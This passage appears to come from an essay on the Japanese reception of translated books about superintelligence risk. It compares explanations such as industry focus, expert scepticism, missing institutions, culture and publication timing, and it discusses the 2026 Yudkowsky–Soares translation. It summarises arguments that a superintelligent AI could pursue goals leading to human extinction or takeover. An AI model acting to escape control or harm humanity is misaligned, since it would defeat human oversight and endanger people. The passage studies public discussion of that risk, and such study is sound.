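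This explanation has better evidence than the others, but the evidence comes from a handful of articles, and some of the writers had professional reasons to write about business. The special issue also included philosophers and science fiction writers, who may have written about other things. People outside Japan were interested in jobs too. Tegmark's book covers jobs at length, so if this explanation were complete, *LIFE3.0* should have done better in Japan than the other two books. There is no comparable count for the Japanese edition to check this against.

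Japanese writers may have ignored the problem of controlling AI because they cared about industry, or they may have written about industry because they had read Kurzweil and not Bostrom. The articles from 2015 can't show which, because none of the three books had been published in Japanese yet. The later texts are weak evidence for the first explanation, because most writers still chose other subjects once the translations were available.

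### Experts and institutions

A leading researcher who calls an argument confused can make people much less likely to take it seriously, especially in a country where few others are explaining it. In his popular 2015 book, Matsuo says the idea that AI might decide to conquer humanity confuses intelligence with life. Living things want to preserve and copy themselves, and he thinks a will to conquer would have to come from such desires, so he sees little point in worrying about it in a machine that isn't alive.

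Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence answers this objection, since it applies even to a machine nobody would call alive, such as Tegmark's sheep-saving robot. But Matsuo's book came out more than two years before the Japanese translation of *Superintelligence*, so many readers would have met the objection first and might have thought it settled the matter. Nishigaki's denial that machines can be autonomous, and Nakano's belief that an AI without a survival instinct stays a convenient tool, rest on similar ideas.

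Expert doubt therefore helps explain why Japanese writers seldom took up the control argument. It does not explain a preference for the singularity, because the same experts doubted that too, and people still bought singularity books. English-speaking experts were also divided, as Brundage's complaint about dismissive op-eds shows.

The English-speaking world differed in having organisations that could answer the doubters. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell each led or helped to found an institute, and their colleagues could give interviews, hold conferences and review the books. In 2016 Ataka said that Japan should start similar work, but few Japanese groups did so while the translations were coming out. Suzuki's project held a workshop on two of Russell's problems, but superintelligence was not its main subject. The Japanese government did not set up an AI safety institute until February 2024,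 almost three years after *AI新生* was published.

The singularity had Japanese backers that the three books lacked, which may help explain the difference in attention. NHK broadcast Tokuda's conversation with Kurzweil, and its publishing company published it as a book in 2007. According to Nitō, the singularity strongly influenced the 30-year vision that the technology company SoftBank announced in 2010. In September 2015, the Japanese edition of the magazine *Wired* held a "Tokyo Singularity Summit".

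When Inoue's book on superintelligence came out, he belonged to a communications ministry panel on networked AI and had co-founded a research group on AI and society. A journalist in Tokyo who wanted a comment on superintelligence could easily have called him. Bostrom had no equivalent in Japan, and the library records for his book and Russell's list no commentary by a local expert.

This explanation accounts for the weak engagement with the control problem better than it accounts for the sales of any one book. Kumon is an exception, since he explained Bostrom's argument in detail without the support of an AI safety institute. However, he read English, and a private policy institute was willing to publish a long report by him.

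### Friendly robots

A common cultural explanation is that people who grew up with Astro Boy and Doraemon see robots as friends, while Westerners think of Frankenstein and the Terminator. If this were the main cause, Japanese readers would never have shown much interest in dangerous machines.

The singularity boom is hard to reconcile with a cultural explanation. Matsuda told his readers that computers might rule or destroy humanity. The description of Daiba's book uses the verb *tachimukau*, which is used for standing up to an opponent. A cultural habit that goes back decades also cannot explain why interest rose so quickly in 2015.

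A weaker version of this explanation fits better. Japanese writers may find the danger as interesting as anyone else does but prefer a different answer to it. For example, Kyoto University has an English description of a book by Deguchi, the philosopher who proposed a fellowship with AI. The university first announces that the singularity will come in 2045 and asks whether AI will dominate humans or become their slave. It then turns to Deguchi's own question of how people can become best friends with AI. It uses the threat to attract readers and presents friendship as the solution.

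Uehara Ryo (2026), a philosopher of science at the University of Tokyo, discussed two translated books in *ＡＩと想像力* ("AI and the imagination"), a column for the *Asahi*, and called the choice between restoring humanity and moving beyond it a very Western concern. He then recommended a book by the game developer Miyake Yoichiro that draws on *Gundam*, *Ghost in the Shell* and Buddhism. Uehara was writing about art and creativity, not extinction, but Deguchi's fellowship and Nakano's "coexistence instinct" suggest that a similar preference exists in discussions of risk. It might make Russell's first principle, that machines should only serve human preferences, less attractive in Japan, but it would not stop people from buying his book.

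### What the books of 2025 and 2026 add

Two recent publications offer a partial test. Nikkei reissued *Superintelligence* at full length in 2025. In April 2026, Hayakawa Shobo, a publisher known for science fiction and translated non-fiction, released *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so governments should stop attempts to build one.

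The Japanese title, *超知能AIをつくれば人類は絶滅する*, means "if we build superintelligent AI, humanity will go extinct". It uses the plain word *chōchinō*, which Nikkei avoided on Bostrom's cover in 2017. The National Diet Library lists the translator as Sakurai Yuko, the length as 283 pages and the price as 2,400 yen. In the description, Hayakawa says an AI cleverer than humans is extremely likely to kill everyone, and promises that the book will explain why and how. The e-book's description is a recommendation from Tegmark, who calls the book the most important of the decade. Hayakawa identifies him as an MIT professor who wrote *LIFE3.0*.

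That last detail is modest evidence that *LIFE3.0* had a reputation in Japan. Publishers usually identify a foreign admirer by whatever will impress buyers, and six years after the translation, Hayakawa thought mentioning Tegmark's book would help sales. But Hayakawa may have chosen that credential simply because the two books share a subject.

The new editions count against the strong form of the format explanation. A publisher that believed length had ruined *Superintelligence* would have abridged it, as NHK Publishing did with Kurzweil's book, but Nikkei kept the whole text. The Hayakawa book is more ambiguous evidence because it is about as short as Daiba's. If it sold better than *Superintelligence*, the reason could be its length, title or publication date.

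The comparison strengthens the case for timing. The Japanese translation of Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out about seven months after the English edition of September 2025, while Bostrom's took 40 months. Japanese publishers can move quickly with a book about control when they expect demand for it. The comparison also weakens the cultural explanation. Japanese culture did not change much between 2017 and 2026, yet a well-known publisher put human extinction in the title of a book for general readers.

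The difficulty is that ChatGPT changed several things at once. Kodansha's *生成AIは、われわれに幸福をもたらすのか？* (2026), a notice for Nishigaki's follow-up to *AI原論*, describes conversational AI as having spread explosively, with no way back. In 2017 readers had to imagine a machine that could hold a conversation, but by 2026 many used one at work. By then the news also gave them reasons to worry, Japan had an AI safety institute, and publishers were bringing out huge numbers of AI books. A better reception in 2026 would therefore be consistent with nearly every explanation here except culture, and it would not show how *Superintelligence* would have done if Nikkei had published it in 2015.

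The best account of how the 2026 book was received comes from Mizutani Kyohei, the former Google consultant, who now works at an AI start-up. He had thought that talk of AI destroying humanity sounded like a conspiracy theory, but when he read the Hayakawa book, he was shocked that he couldn't refute it outright. He began reading more widely, and in late October 2026 he posted his thoughts on X, mainly for his wife. By early December the post had more than 2.1 million impressions, and some young people told him it had made them anxious about the future.

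Mizutani then chose the book as the first of his five recommendations, and the one to read if you read only one. He also told readers not to feel they had to finish all five, because many were thick or translated, which slightly supports the format explanation. His earlier attitude may matter more. He had a graduate degree in engineering from the University of Tokyo and worked in AI, and all three translations had been on sale for years, yet he had apparently not met the argument that AI could cause extinction in a form he took seriously. He is only one reader, but the three books would have had to reach readers like him to get more attention.

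The 2.1 million impressions on his post count the times X showed it on someone's screen, so they do not measure the book's popularity. He thought that a series of cyberattacks had made people more worried about AI.

The post also followed a series of news stories about human extinction. On 11 September, Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, reported in *「超知能」ＡＩが"人類滅亡招く"* that Jacob Coxon had left the AI company Anthropic, warning that superintelligence would wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. In October, Kodansha's *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ* (2026) promoted a different book on advanced AI by citing his resignation and a warning made at the UN Human Rights Council the day before he resigned. This coverage could explain any rise in the Hayakawa book's sales that autumn.

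A few signs of interest date from before September. In August Uehara mentioned extinction risk as one of the subjects of the flood of new AI books. Kodansha's *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* (2026) describes another Kodansha book, which seems to be a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. The book's publicity rejects the claim that superintelligent AI will make humanity extinct, which it puts in quotation marks and in nearly the words of Hayakawa's title. Kodansha had a review online two days after Coxon resigned, so the author must have written the book before the news. The book instead offers a redesign of civilisation and a strategy for Japan. Hiroguchi's article had also turned to Japan's national position eleven years earlier.

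A fairer test would compare books published after ChatGPT. In April 2026, the same month as the Hayakawa book, Soshisha published *AI過大評価社会*, a 416-page translation of a sceptical book about AI by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In August the *Asahi* printed a review by Ide Eisaku (2026), *「AI過大評価社会」書評*, whose headline refers to the book's clear answer on whether AI might come to rule people. Both books are translations and came out amid the same news. If the Hayakawa book, which is shorter and more alarming, turns out to have far more readers on Booklog or Dokusho Meter, neither timing nor ChatGPT can explain the difference.
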